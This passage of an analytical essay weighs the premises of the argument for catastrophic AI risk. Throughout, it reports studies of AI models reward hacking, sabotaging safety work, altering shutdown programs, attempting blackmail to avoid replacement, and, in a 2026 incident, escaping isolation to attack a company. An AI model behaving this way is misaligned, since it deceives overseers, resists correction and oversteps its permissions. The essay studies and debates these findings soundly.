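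METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) challenges that conclusion. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend, as the boat did. METR gave OpenAI's model o3 difficult AI research engineering tasks and found reward hacking in 39 of 128 runs, or about 30%. In one run, the model had to write a fast program. It found the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated, returned that, and disabled the speed measurement. When METR asked the model ten times whether this behavior followed the user's intentions, all ten answers were no. The model could identify what the user wanted, but that had not been enough to make it act accordingly.

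The rate was only 0.7% on a larger set of general tasks. METR thought the rates differed mainly because the research tasks let the model see how the scoring worked. A skeptic can therefore treat the result as a fault in the tests and recommend hiding the scoring software. That would stop some of the cheating, but METR had not trained the model to cheat. The model already had the tendency, presumably because similar shortcuts had earned reward in earlier training.

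In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a version of which appeared in *Nature* in January 2026, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered requests for code with insecure code, without telling the user it was insecure. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for example saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model did not do this, and neither did a model trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user asked for it for a computer security class.

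This comparison is the most informative part of the experiment. The code was the same in both cases, so the apparent intention behind it seems to have mattered. The skeptic's best reply is that the model had learned to imitate a malicious character from its training text, and that saying alarming things is different from pursuing a goal. The model also gave alarming answers much less often on a wider set of questions. Still, nobody intended narrow training on code to change the model's answers about humanity.

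MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, used a setup closer to ordinary training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that allowed such cheating. It learned to cheat, and around the same time it began to misbehave in other ways. When the researchers asked it to help write software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. Further training on conversations made it appear well behaved in similar conversations, but it remained misaligned in some tasks where it acted on its own.

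A skeptic can point out that the researchers supplied the cheating methods and chose tasks that were easy to exploit. But the documents taught the model to cheat on tests, and the researchers did not train it to sabotage safety work.

They also found that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting reduced the broader misalignment by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated. Anthropic said it had begun using this technique to train its Claude models. This supports the view that ordinary development will deal with such problems, since the people who found the problem also found a way to reduce it. But they had designed the study to look for misalignment and knew which tasks the model could cheat on. A developer who didn't know that a task was open to cheating would have had no reason to tell the model that cheating was acceptable.

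None of the three experiments shows that a model had a stable goal. A model that attempts sabotage in 12% of runs may be following a habit that certain prompts trigger, or imitating a character for a while. To show a goal in Ngo's sense, researchers would need to find that the model produces the same unintended outcome across many tasks and changes its methods when an obstacle blocks the usual one.

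## The third premise: AI will have reasons to resist being switched off

If a system does pursue a goal, being switched off could keep it from achieving that goal. Gates told interviewees the story of the AI executive and its one-page memo, then asked what they thought of the argument that such a system would have a reason to prevent its own shutdown, and that this is dangerous.

Of the 91 people who answered, 55 called the argument valid at some point and 51 called it invalid, so at least 15 said both. The argument for premise 2 had also been accepted by 55 people, but they were not all the same people. Among the 68 academics who answered both questions, only 44% accepted both arguments. Reinforcement-learning researchers had been among the most receptive to premise 2, but roughly 40% of them never accepted the argument for premise 3, the same share as among all interviewees.

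### "Nobody would design it that way"

The most common objection was that nobody would give an advanced system a loss function that creates these incentives or lets them cause trouble. Someone who says this may mean only that engineers won't program a wish to survive. That is consistent with Gates's story, in which the executive avoids shutdown only because it would reduce profit. But they may also mean that engineers will add something to the objective that makes the system accept shutdown. This is a real proposal, and repeating the story doesn't answer it.

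A machine-learning researcher might also doubt this premise for a technical reason. When a model learns to label photographs, training calculates the loss separately for each example, so the model can't reduce its loss by staying switched on. The argument applies only to systems whose present actions affect how well they do later. An explainer who talks about "the loss function" in general leaves out that condition.

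The other common objection was that people, or other AI systems, would oversee the system and prevent the problem. Someone can say this and still expect the incentive to arise, so it is an objection to premise 4 rather than premise 3. It came up because Gates asked about the incentive and the danger in the same question.

Field's survey separates the two issues somewhat better. Of its respondents, 35% agreed that people can always turn off an AI system that behaves badly, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and 51% agreed that drives toward self-preservation and control will emerge. On the five-point agreement scale, academics averaged 2.93 for the statement about turning AI off, compared with 1.29 for safety researchers. For the statement about drives, the averages were much closer, at 3.35 and 3.71. If a larger sample of safety researchers gave similar answers,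 the two groups would disagree mainly about premise 4. Agreement that people can always turn AI off also varied with how soon respondents wanted AGI, averaging 3.4 among those who wanted it soon and 1.8 among those who thought nobody should ever build it.

The statement about drives differs slightly from premise 3. Field asked whether drives would "spontaneously emerge", which suggests something like an instinct. A respondent could reject that and still expect a system to avoid shutdown whenever shutdown would interfere with its task.

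### The 2019 exchange

The same confusion affected a public argument among four well-known researchers. In September 2019, LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in *Scientific American* that people overestimate the threat of an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Stuart Russell and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio replied on Facebook. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019) reproduces the discussion.

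Russell described a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions, moves between states and collects rewards. In his example, the agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human may switch the agent off, but the agent can press a button that switches off the human first. However small the chance that the human will interfere, the best policy includes pressing the button, even though Russell did not put hatred or a survival instinct into the model.

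LeCun said he understood this but thought it mattered only in "a fantasy world" where people could design superintelligent machines yet gave them foolish objectives without safeguards. He compared this to building cars without brakes, and said engineers could add terms to the objective if unexpected problems appeared. He also pointed out that the robot has no reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee. That is right for a task that ends, but the owner of Gates's AI executive will want profits every year, so that system would continue to have a reason to preserve itself.

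Zador denied that attacking the human would be the best solution. A small calculation supports him. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the human will switch the robot off before it delivers the coffee, and a 5% chance that an attack will fail and lead people to destroy the robot. The robot then succeeds 99% of the time if it leaves the human alone, but only 95% if it attacks. Russell replied, correctly, that pressing the button was optimal in the MDP he had defined. His example proves that a robot can have an incentive to resist being switched off without a survival instinct, but not that real situations resemble the example.

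Zador also said that an all-powerful robot would have alternatives to killing, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a shielded off switch was one of the things he wanted to avoid. Zador objected to the violence in the story, but premise 3 requires only that the system prevent people from switching it off.

Each participant took something different for granted about where dangerous behavior comes from.

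| Participant | Source of the danger | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Objectives that people have designed badly | People will notice the fault and still be able to change the objective |
| Zador | A tendency to dominate, which people wrongly project onto machines | Resisting humans would usually be riskier than leaving them alone |
| Russell | Any fixed objective that leaves out something people value | Capable systems will optimize the objective people give them |
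| Bengio | A gap between the objective and human values | As systems become more powerful, the gap does more harm and leaves less time for correction |

The participants exposed some of these assumptions when they discussed Facebook, where LeCun worked. LeCun mentioned that the company had stopped maximizing clicks. Russell took this as proof that competent people do give powerful systems the wrong objective, while LeCun saw it as an ordinary correction of a mistake. The example supports both interpretations, but it can't show what would happen if a system had a reason to prevent the correction and could do so.

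LeCun questioned Russell's assumption, saying that engineers train today's systems in advance to optimize an objective and that the systems then carry out their task "with no regards to the objective". Turner stressed a similar distinction, between a reward and a learned goal, three years later. LeCun also argued that instrumental goals are much weaker drives than built-in ones, since otherwise solitary animals such as orangutans would try to dominate others. Russell can't answer that point with his MDP, because an optimal agent by definition takes every step that increases its reward.

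Bengio thought that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of solving the alignment problem, and that Russell was unwilling to accept the remaining risk. If so, the three could agree that AI would have an incentive to resist being switched off and still disagree about how much to worry.

### Counting the goals that favor staying on

Zador had in effect asked how often Russell's conclusion would hold. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to answer a similar question by examining how many possible reward functions make avoiding shutdown optimal.

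Suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one end state, or continue, which lets it choose among three others. It stays in its end state forever, and only the reward there counts. Each of the four end states has an independent reward drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, with no term for survival. Each is therefore equally likely to have the highest reward, so the best policy avoids shutdown in 3/4 of cases. If continuing led to 99 end states, the share would be 99%.

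Now suppose the designers add a bonus b to the reward for shutdown. If the shutdown state's own random reward is u, its total is u + b. As long as this total is below 1, all three other rewards fall below it with probability (u + b)³. The share of cases in which the best policy avoids shutdown is therefore

∫₀¹⁻ᵇ [1 − (u + b)³] du = (1 − b) − (1 − b⁴)/4

| Bonus for shutdown | Share of cases that favor staying on |
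|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 27% |
| 1 | 0% |

The agent has the same choices in every row, and only the assumed spread of goals changes. Adding more end states can't fully undo the bonus either, since with a bonus of 0.5 the share never rises above 50%. But the designers can't simply choose the largest bonus, because with a bonus of 1 the agent always shuts down at once and is useless.

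Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards to different states, without assuming that rewards are uniform. When the agent maximizes its average reward over the long run, at least as many reassignments favor staying on as favor shutdown. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions favor avoiding the ghosts, even though most look nothing like the game's score.

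The bonus doesn't contradict this theorem. If the designers move the 0.5 bonus from shutdown to one of the other three end states, the share that favors staying on rises from 27% to 91%. The average over all four placements is 75% again. But designers wouldn't choose a placement at random, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they usually try to specify a good reward function. The paper adds that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. An interviewee who told Gates that nobody would design the loss function that way was disputing which reward functions designers are likely to choose, and the theorem can't settle that.

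The result also depends on the agent choosing optimally and looking ahead. If continuing leads first to a waiting state with its own random reward, an agent that considers only the next reward is comparing two random numbers, and it avoids shutdown only half the time. Turner and colleagues note that learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, though they expected their main conclusions to carry over.

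### Gaps that safety researchers found themselves

Some safety researchers had used a more general argument to connect intelligence with goals. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each exchange. A trader could lead them around this circle and collect pennies forever. Under the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent whose choices satisfy a few conditions, including one that rules out circular preferences, acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. These researchers argued that an intelligent system would avoid such losses and would therefore maximize a utility function, which would give it goals and a reason to protect itself.

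Rohin Shah, a safety researcher and one of Turner's coauthors, showed in a 2018 post that the last step doesn't follow. Any behavior maximizes some utility function, because the function can give the highest value to exactly that history of behavior. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same argument. A robot that only twitched would count as coherent, but it would have no reason to resist being switched off.

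Shah later illustrated the problem another way, with a system that could predict everything perfectly. Such a system would never face a gamble, so the theorem would imply little more than that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Hardly anyone would expect a catastrophe to follow from that alone, yet better prediction should not by itself weaken the case for AI risk.

The argument therefore needs another premise, that the system chooses its actions for their effects on the world. Shah thought developers would probably build such systems, but he based this on intuition, not on the theorem. Other researchers thought he had gone too far. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reader called his argument "technically sound" but thought it missed an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply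 a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argued against his conclusion. An explainer can defend the extra premise more directly by pointing out that developers reward systems for getting results on long tasks, which is evidence about training that a skeptic can examine.

Turner came to doubt the importance of his work. He had explained the theorems informally in a December 2019 post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. In May 2023, he added a note at the top saying that the post was correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gave a badly unrealistic picture of the role of reward functions. The theorems count reward functions, so applying the count to trained systems requires assuming that each system pursues the reward its developers used. If that assumption is wrong, the 3/4 in the example doesn't show that about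 three-quarters of trained systems would avoid shutdown.

Years earlier, Richard Ngo had warned Turner that optimal policies were a poor model of systems that are merely very capable, because the optimal policy in anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and need infinite computing power. Turner compared his approach to modeling a cow as a sphere and adding the important details later. He eventually wrote that he had been "very wrong to disagree", and that ignoring Ngo had made his work much less useful.

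*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that agents choose optimally. It considers decision-making procedures that people can point at different outcomes by changing a setting, such as the reward, and proves that this flexibility is enough to produce a tendency to seek power. The proof removes Ngo's objection about optimal policies, but it still relies on counting possible settings, and developers don't choose settings at random. The philosopher Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the leading theorems of this kind face five challenges.

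None of this refutes the informal argument for premise 3. A system that plans to bring about some future result still has a reason to remain able to do so. The theorems don't establish how likely developers are to build such a system, or how likely its reason to stay on is to outweigh everything else in its objective.

### Uncertainty about the goal

In 2019, Russell assumed that people give a system a fixed objective. He proposed instead to build systems that are uncertain about what people want. He had worked out one case with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017).

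In the game, a system tries to do what a person values, but it doesn't know how much the person values a particular action. Call this value U. The system can act immediately, which is worth U, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and let the person decide. A person who knows U and chooses rationally will allow the action if U is positive and switch the system off if it is negative. Deferring to the person is therefore worth

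E[max(U, 0)]

where E stands for the average over the system's uncertainty. This is never less than the value of acting immediately or switching off.

Suppose the system gives the action a 70% chance of being worth 10 and a 30% chance of being worth −20. Acting immediately is worth 1 on average, but deferring is worth 7, because the person will prevent the bad outcome. The system has a reason to leave the off switch working, since the person's decision contains information the system lacks.

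This depends on how often the person makes mistakes and how uncertain the system is. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth 7 − 13e, which is better than acting as long as e is below 46%. If the system becomes 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so the system should defer only if the person is wrong less than 2% of the time. As the system learns more about what people want, it has less reason to let them interfere. If it is confident but mistaken, it may disable the switch when people most need it. Ryan Carey made a similar criticism in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), showing that the incentive to obey can disappear when the designers have given the system a wrong model of human values.

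The game also assumes that the system is trying to do what the person values, and that assumption may be false if premise 2 is true. Still, the game shows that premise 3 isn't true of every system with a goal. Skeptics who expect engineers to add safeguards also get a specific design to defend.

### Models that face shutdown

Since 2025, researchers have tested how language models respond to the prospect of shutdown or replacement. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research gave models a series of simple problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. Some models altered the shutdown program so they could continue, sometimes even when the researchers had told them to allow the shutdown.

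Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they repeated the test with a prompt that clearly prioritized shutdown, and the models they tested stopped resisting. In Palisade's later tests, clearer instructions also reduced resistance, but some models still resisted at times. Resistance varied with how strongly the prompt suggested that the model's survival was at stake.

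If confusion explains the results, the tests don't show a survival drive, but premise 3 doesn't require one. A model that disables a shutdown program because it treats finishing the task as more important is doing roughly what Russell's coffee robot does. A clearer prompt can stop it, which supports the skeptics on a different point, that designers can remove the incentive when they know about it. Neither result shows what a more capable system would do over months of work, when its instructions could conflict in ways nobody had foreseen.

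In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described a test in which the model, working as a company's assistant, read emails revealing that the company would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Anthropic reported that the model often tried to blackmail the engineer. The researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid replacement, so we can infer little from the result about how often this would happen in ordinary use. Skeptics can also argue that the model was continuing a familiar kind of story about a threatened machine.

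If a system resists replacement only to protect its goal, it should have little reason to resist a more capable successor with the same goal. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail more often when the emails implied that its replacement had different values, as the argument predicts. But it still often did so when the emails said that the replacement shared its values and was more capable. Instrumental reasoning doesn't easily explain those cases, and imitation of human characters who fear replacement might explain them better.

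## The fourth and fifth premises: failures will go uncorrected and be catastrophic

When a model attempts blackmail in a laboratory test, researchers can read the transcript, report the problem and change the training. Such behavior leads to disaster only if two more premises hold: testing and oversight fail to correct the fault in time (premise 4), and the result is catastrophic (premise 5). Gates did not ask about either premise separately, so interviewees had to work out both from the phrase "and this is dangerous."

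An explainer can easily miss that these are separate claims. Someone who pictures a system far more capable than people may assume it will get past its overseers. A machine-learning researcher may instead picture a product in development that will go through months of testing before a fault could cause any harm.

The interviewees raised their own objections. Some said that developers would test the systems and fix any problems before release, which was also a common reason for rejecting premise 2. Others pointed to oversight by people or other AI systems. Seventeen of the 97 said that misuse was a bigger problem, and 11 thought AI was less dangerous than other large-scale risks. Gates did not ask everyone to make these comparisons, so more people may have held these views.

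The objections point to four assumptions that Gates's questions did not state.

| Unstated assumption | Premise it supports | What a skeptic may expect instead |
|---|---|---|
| Failures will not show themselves early, while they are small | 4 | Testing will reveal them before release |
| Capability will grow faster than people's ability to correct it | 4 | Companies, governments and researchers will keep up |
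| Other AI systems will not contain the one that fails | 4 | Well-behaved systems will stop the others |
| A single failure could be impossible to undo | 5 | People will recover and learn from it, as they have before |

### What testing can rule out

Testing works well for faults that are common and that appear under test conditions. Rare faults are harder to exclude. If a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, the probability that n independent tests all go well is

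(1 − p)ⁿ

If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 10,000 such tests, the failure rate could still be 0.03%, which is 300 failures a day for a system that handles a million requests a day. A company can tolerate that if the failures are rude answers and it can fix them afterwards, but not if one of them does permanent damage.

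The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is the harder condition to meet. *Giving AIs safe motivations* describes the central difficulty as "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers need a system that will turn down a real opportunity to seize power, but they can't safely give it one to see what it does. They can only stage a fake opportunity and hope the system behaves the same way with a real one. If premise 3 is true, a system that recognizes the fake has a reason to behave well during the test.

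The alignment researcher Paul Christiano is more hopeful about testing. He thinks researchers can almost certainly reproduce reward hacking in the laboratory and measure whether their remedies work, in a way that should carry over to an AI takeover. Deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training to hide its goals, is a harder case. He puts the chance that researchers can study it the same way, if it arises, above 50%.

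This is a better version of the interviewees' objection because it doesn't require testing the dangerous act itself. An example of what Christiano has in mind is the experiment in which telling a model that cheating was acceptable reduced its wider misbehavior. His argument depends on whether remedies found in weaker systems will keep working in stronger ones. Saying only that "you can't test for a takeover" doesn't answer his argument.

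### Leaving it to companies and governments

Even when testing reveals a fault, the developer may release the system anyway. Some skeptics trust companies and existing laws to prevent this. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Yoshua Bengio replies that what is profitable for a company can differ from what is good for the public. He also argues that nobody yet knows how to make an AI system behave as its developers intend if it is more capable than people.

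These replies support premise 4 in different ways. Companies may not try hard enough because they want to protect profits, and better laws could fix that. But even a careful company under strict laws could fail because it lacks the necessary knowledge. Proposing regulation therefore answers only the first point, though regulation could give researchers more time to work on the second.

Bengio also responds to the hope that good AI systems will defend everyone against bad ones, arguing that an attacker may have the advantage because it can choose where to strike while the defenders have to protect everything. For example, someone could prepare an engineered virus in secret, and others could start on a vaccine only after finding it. But the balance depends on the kind of attack. In software, defenders can use the same AI systems to find and repair weaknesses before anyone exploits them.

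Other skeptics compare worrying about AI to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of infinite reward is worth pursuing. Bengio rejects the comparison because the estimated probabilities of catastrophe are not tiny. The median of 5% in the 2023 survey of AI researchers gives him some support, since it shows that many experts assign the danger a substantial probability. But a skeptic who thinks those experts are repeating a bad argument has no reason to adopt their figure.

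### Misuse and other worries

Many researchers share the view that misuse matters more. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London survey of AI researchers. According to Responsible AI UK, 11% were most worried about malicious use, 10% about misuse, 9% about misinformation and 7% about jobs. Only 3% named the long-term threat that out-of-control AI might pose to human existence, which was not among the ten most common concerns.

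We can't infer from the 3% how many researchers reject premise 4 or 5, since someone who gives human extinction a 5% chance might still name misinformation because it is already happening.

Someone who fears misuse may already accept much of what premise 5 requires. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* mentions that researchers repurposed a drug-design AI system to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than known ones. A person who thinks a terrorist could kill millions with such a system agrees that AI could help cause harm on that scale, but may still doubt that an AI system would do so without a human directing it. That doubt is about premises 2 and 3, so answering it with more examples of what AI could do only defends a claim the listener already accepts.

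Some of Field's respondents had a different kind of harm in mind. One said the top misconception about catastrophic AI risk is that it comes from rogue AI, when the real danger is slow damage to society, such as fake news that undermines a shared view of the world, automation that increases inequality, and autonomous weapons that lead to more conflict. None of these requires a system to escape control, but they raise a version of premise 4, because gradual harm can also go uncorrected if nobody has the authority or the incentive to stop it.

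### Overstated, but worth worrying about

In the same survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, while 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Academics leaned toward agreeing with both statements, averaging 3.27 and 3.95 on the five-point scale. The two answers are compatible. Someone who hears warnings of a 50% chance of extinction but puts it at 2% should call the risk overstated, but may still think that a 2% chance should concern any researcher who could reduce it.

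Academics and the few safety researchers in the sample disagreed more about whether the risks are overstated than about whether researchers should be concerned. Academics averaged 1.7 points higher on the first statement, while the gap on the second was about 0.8 points. An explainer therefore has reason to ask a skeptic which warnings seem exaggerated and what probability the skeptic would give instead. Someone who says 2% either accepts that all five premises could be true together or is thinking of a different route to catastrophe, such as misuse.

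### LeCun and Yampolskiy

Koçak and colleagues used language models to compare podcast guests' arguments. They traced the conflict between Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy to three questions: whether AI capability will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, whether a large population of well-behaved AI systems could make catastrophic failures recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures against new technologies applies to failures that nobody could recover from. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable, so their disagreement is not about values.

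LeCun expects people to have personal AI assistants at least as capable as any AI system that tries to manipulate them. These assistants would block such attempts, as a spam filter blocks unwanted email. He adds that every technological breakthrough has led to countermeasures, and that knowledge spreads through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy replies, in effect, that existential risks allow no second chance. He also expects AI systems to modify themselves and store parts of their code elsewhere, which would make it impossible to maintain any guarantee about their behavior.

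Their conclusions are less opposed than they sound. LeCun concludes that the risks are manageable, Yampolskiy that permanent safety is impossible to guarantee. Both things are true of air travel. Nobody can guarantee that no airliner will ever crash, but after each crash investigators find the cause and airlines change their other planes. The missing guarantee matters much more if people can't recover from the first failure. If the chance of such a failure is 1% a year, the chance of at least one within a century is

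1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If people could survive the failures, the same 1% would mean about one accident in a century, and the lessons from it might make the next less likely. But a constant 1% is a pessimistic assumption, because small accidents and near misses could lead to better safety long before any irreversible failure.

LeCun's defense by other AI systems also assumes, without saying so, that the good systems differ from the bad ones in the relevant way. Developers would probably train both by much the same methods, so premise 2 could apply to the good systems as well. Suppose three AI monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same action only 0.1% of the time. If they share a blind spot, perhaps because they learned from the same data, that figure could be 10%. For Yampolskiy's side to be right, either the faults must be widely shared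 or the attacker must be so far ahead that the number of defenders doesn't matter.

History can't easily settle whether a failure of advanced AI could be unrecoverable. Humanity has survived every technological accident so far, but that would be true whether unrecoverable failures are impossible or just haven't happened yet. Past countermeasures are good evidence about the kinds of failure people have already faced, so anyone who relies on them has to explain why a failure of advanced AI would be similar.

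In the language models' analysis, LeCun's conclusion has three separate supporting arguments, while Yampolskiy's rests on a single argument with many connected premises. A listener who refutes LeCun's spam filter argument may therefore leave his other two unaffected, but one false premise would weaken Yampolskiy's case more.

### Doubts from inside the safety community

Some people who worked on AI risk also defended LeCun's expectation of gradual progress. In 2020, Ben Garfinkel wrote in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* that he no longer found the central argument of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* very compelling. Garfinkel worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, and still considered AI safety a high priority.

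One of Garfinkel's doubts was about speed. In the classic arguments, one system suddenly goes from unremarkable to far more capable than everyone else, before people can react. Garfinkel thought people would be less likely to be caught off guard if AI systems instead became more general step by step. A reader replied that even in a fairly slow transition, a modest jump at the end might be enough for a single system to dominate.

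Another commenter defended the older ideas that a system of any intelligence could have almost any goal, that most goals give a system instrumental reasons to protect itself, and that progress will eventually become fast. The commenter thought that all three were true and that any argument for AI risk needs them, along with additional assumptions. For example, the explainer has to show that the way developers actually build AI could produce the dangerous goals. On this view, the mistake was to treat a rough first outline as the whole argument.

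Garfinkel agreed about the ideas on goals and self-protection. He thought they were correct as traditionally stated but far from enough to establish a high level of risk, although many presentations had treated them as nearly enough. He disagreed about speed. He pointed out that the classic arguments predict a sudden, extreme acceleration confined to one place, not just faster progress. If that prediction is wrong, the classic argument has a false premise, and adding assumptions won't repair it. An explainer would then need a new argument for premise 4 that works when progress is gradual.

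Premise 4 can hold even if AI progress is gradual, because gradual progress can still be too fast for people to correct failures in time. METR's time horizons have doubled every several months, while regulators may need years to agree on a rule, and researchers may need as long to understand a new kind of failure. Premise 4 depends on the speed of AI progress relative to the speed of correction, and "gradual" describes only the first.

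Garfinkel was unsure why the safety community had taken so long to examine these arguments. He thought people had deferred to each other too much, and noted that critics could have published many of the arguments for gradual progress a decade earlier, as some, including Robin Hanson and Katja Grace, had done. Another participant remembered the period differently and hadn't noticed a shift in most people's views. Even so, Garfinkel's account suggests how an unstated assumption can last for years among people who discuss an argument constantly, if they all learned the argument from someone they trusted and so had no reason to ask about the missing step.

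### Three popular arguments against existential risk

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* reconstructs three arguments from the media and finds all of them unconvincing as reasons to neglect the danger. Two of them challenge how people spend their attention and resources, and the third directly challenges premise 4.

According to the Distraction Argument, talk of existential risk distracts from the harm AI does today by increasing hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate policy discussions, turning public attention to the future and leading politicians to legislate for it. The paper finds little evidence for these effects. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise in investment, and executives influenced policy in other industries long before anyone discussed AI risk. In 2024, California's governor signed several bills on current problems such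 as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. The paper also argues that attention to one kind of harm does not always reduce attention to the other, though it accepts that there may be some trade-offs. Bengio's essay likewise argues that society can work on both.

Even if the Distraction Argument succeeded, it would not make any of the five premises less likely, because discussing a danger can distract from other problems whether or not the danger is real. When a skeptic says "this is a distraction", the explainer should therefore ask whether the skeptic thinks the danger is unreal or only that other problems deserve the effort more.

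According to the Argument from Human Frailty, AI is dangerous only because of human weaknesses, so people should work on those instead of takeover scenarios. The paper replies that people may need to study the scenarios to learn which weaknesses matter. It also questions whether frailty is always necessary, because separate research groups could each act reasonably and still create a danger together. A defender could call that lack of coordination a frailty too, but if every mistake counts as frailty, the argument shows only that people can prevent disasters by avoiding the mistakes that cause them. The paper adds that people may be unable to overcome their weaknesses well enough, a possibility that also supports premise 4.

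According to the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, people could stop a dangerous system at several points. They could decide not to build it, keep control of its electricity and computer chips, refuse to automate the whole economy, keep weapons out of its reach or turn it off. Some proponents add that a superintelligent system would want to preserve humanity because it would depend on people for its supplies.

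According to the paper, relying on the later checkpoints means underestimating a superintelligent system. Such a system could earn money, manipulate people, break into computers and copy itself before anyone tried to switch it off. Deciding not to build it is more promising, but people would need to recognize the danger beforehand and cooperate. An open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause, but no leading AI company took part.

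The argument also falls short of what a skeptic needs, because its conclusion is only that humans *have the ability* to prevent the threat. Premise 4 is about whether they will do so in time, and people often fail to use abilities they have. The paper's reply depends on an assumption too, since it is about whether humans could stop a system that already exceeds them in almost everything. A skeptic who expects gradual progress will say that people would meet many weaker systems first and use each as a checkpoint. The two sides would then be disagreeing over the same question that divided LeCun and Yampolskiy.

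### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, a set of weaker systems did cause such a failure. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating on cybersecurity broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI and METR published reports on the incident in August. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

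The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible, and moved to contain them. People noticed the attack only after it was over, although Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had once dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity by asking whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off.

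Several protections had failed. The agents could communicate when they should have been isolated, they could reach a company outside the test, and OpenAI did not connect them to the attack until a week after it ended. The agents' purpose may have limited the harm more than any safeguard did. METR judged that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring software worked, rather than to steal the answers. A system with that aim has little reason to continue once it understands the scoring, or to damage anything that isn't in its way.

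A skeptic can cite the incident as evidence against both premises. The failure was visible and came while the systems were still too weak to do irreparable damage, as someone who expects gradual progress would predict. OpenAI identified the agents, allowed outside investigators to study the incident, and paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Because the agents were taking a cybersecurity test, the skeptic can also argue that people had set them to work on attacks and then failed to confine them properly, which is an engineering mistake that can be fixed in the usual way.

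A worried researcher can point out that the test itself caused the harm, which is a problem for anyone who relies on testing to prevent it. The incident also counts against the hope that AI systems will restrain each other, since more than half of the agents joined in and the roughly 500 others did not prevent the attack. LeCun could fairly reply that his defense requires a more varied population, because copies of one model are likely to share the same faults. The researcher's best evidence is the delay in finding the agents. If their goal had been irreversible and achievable in less than nine days, finding them on 20 July would have been too late.

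Neither reading settles how likely a catastrophe is, because the agents weren't trying to cause one and no one has shown that they could. The dates do suggest that the skeptic has to show that people will find failures before an AI system can do permanent damage, and will keep doing so as the systems improve, while the worried researcher has to give a believable account of how a system could do such damage before people found the failure.

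## Ideological Turing tests: procedure, scoring and results

A skeptic and a worried researcher could each write the other's account of the Hugging Face break-in, then ask readers which accounts are genuine. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed this kind of test in a 2011 post, *The Ideological Turing Test*. Another economist, Paul Krugman, had said in an interview that liberals can explain what conservatives think, but that opponents of Keynesian economics "can't get it remotely right" when they try to explain it. Caplan doubted that liberals were better at explaining opposing views, but he agreed that the ability matters and wanted to measure it.

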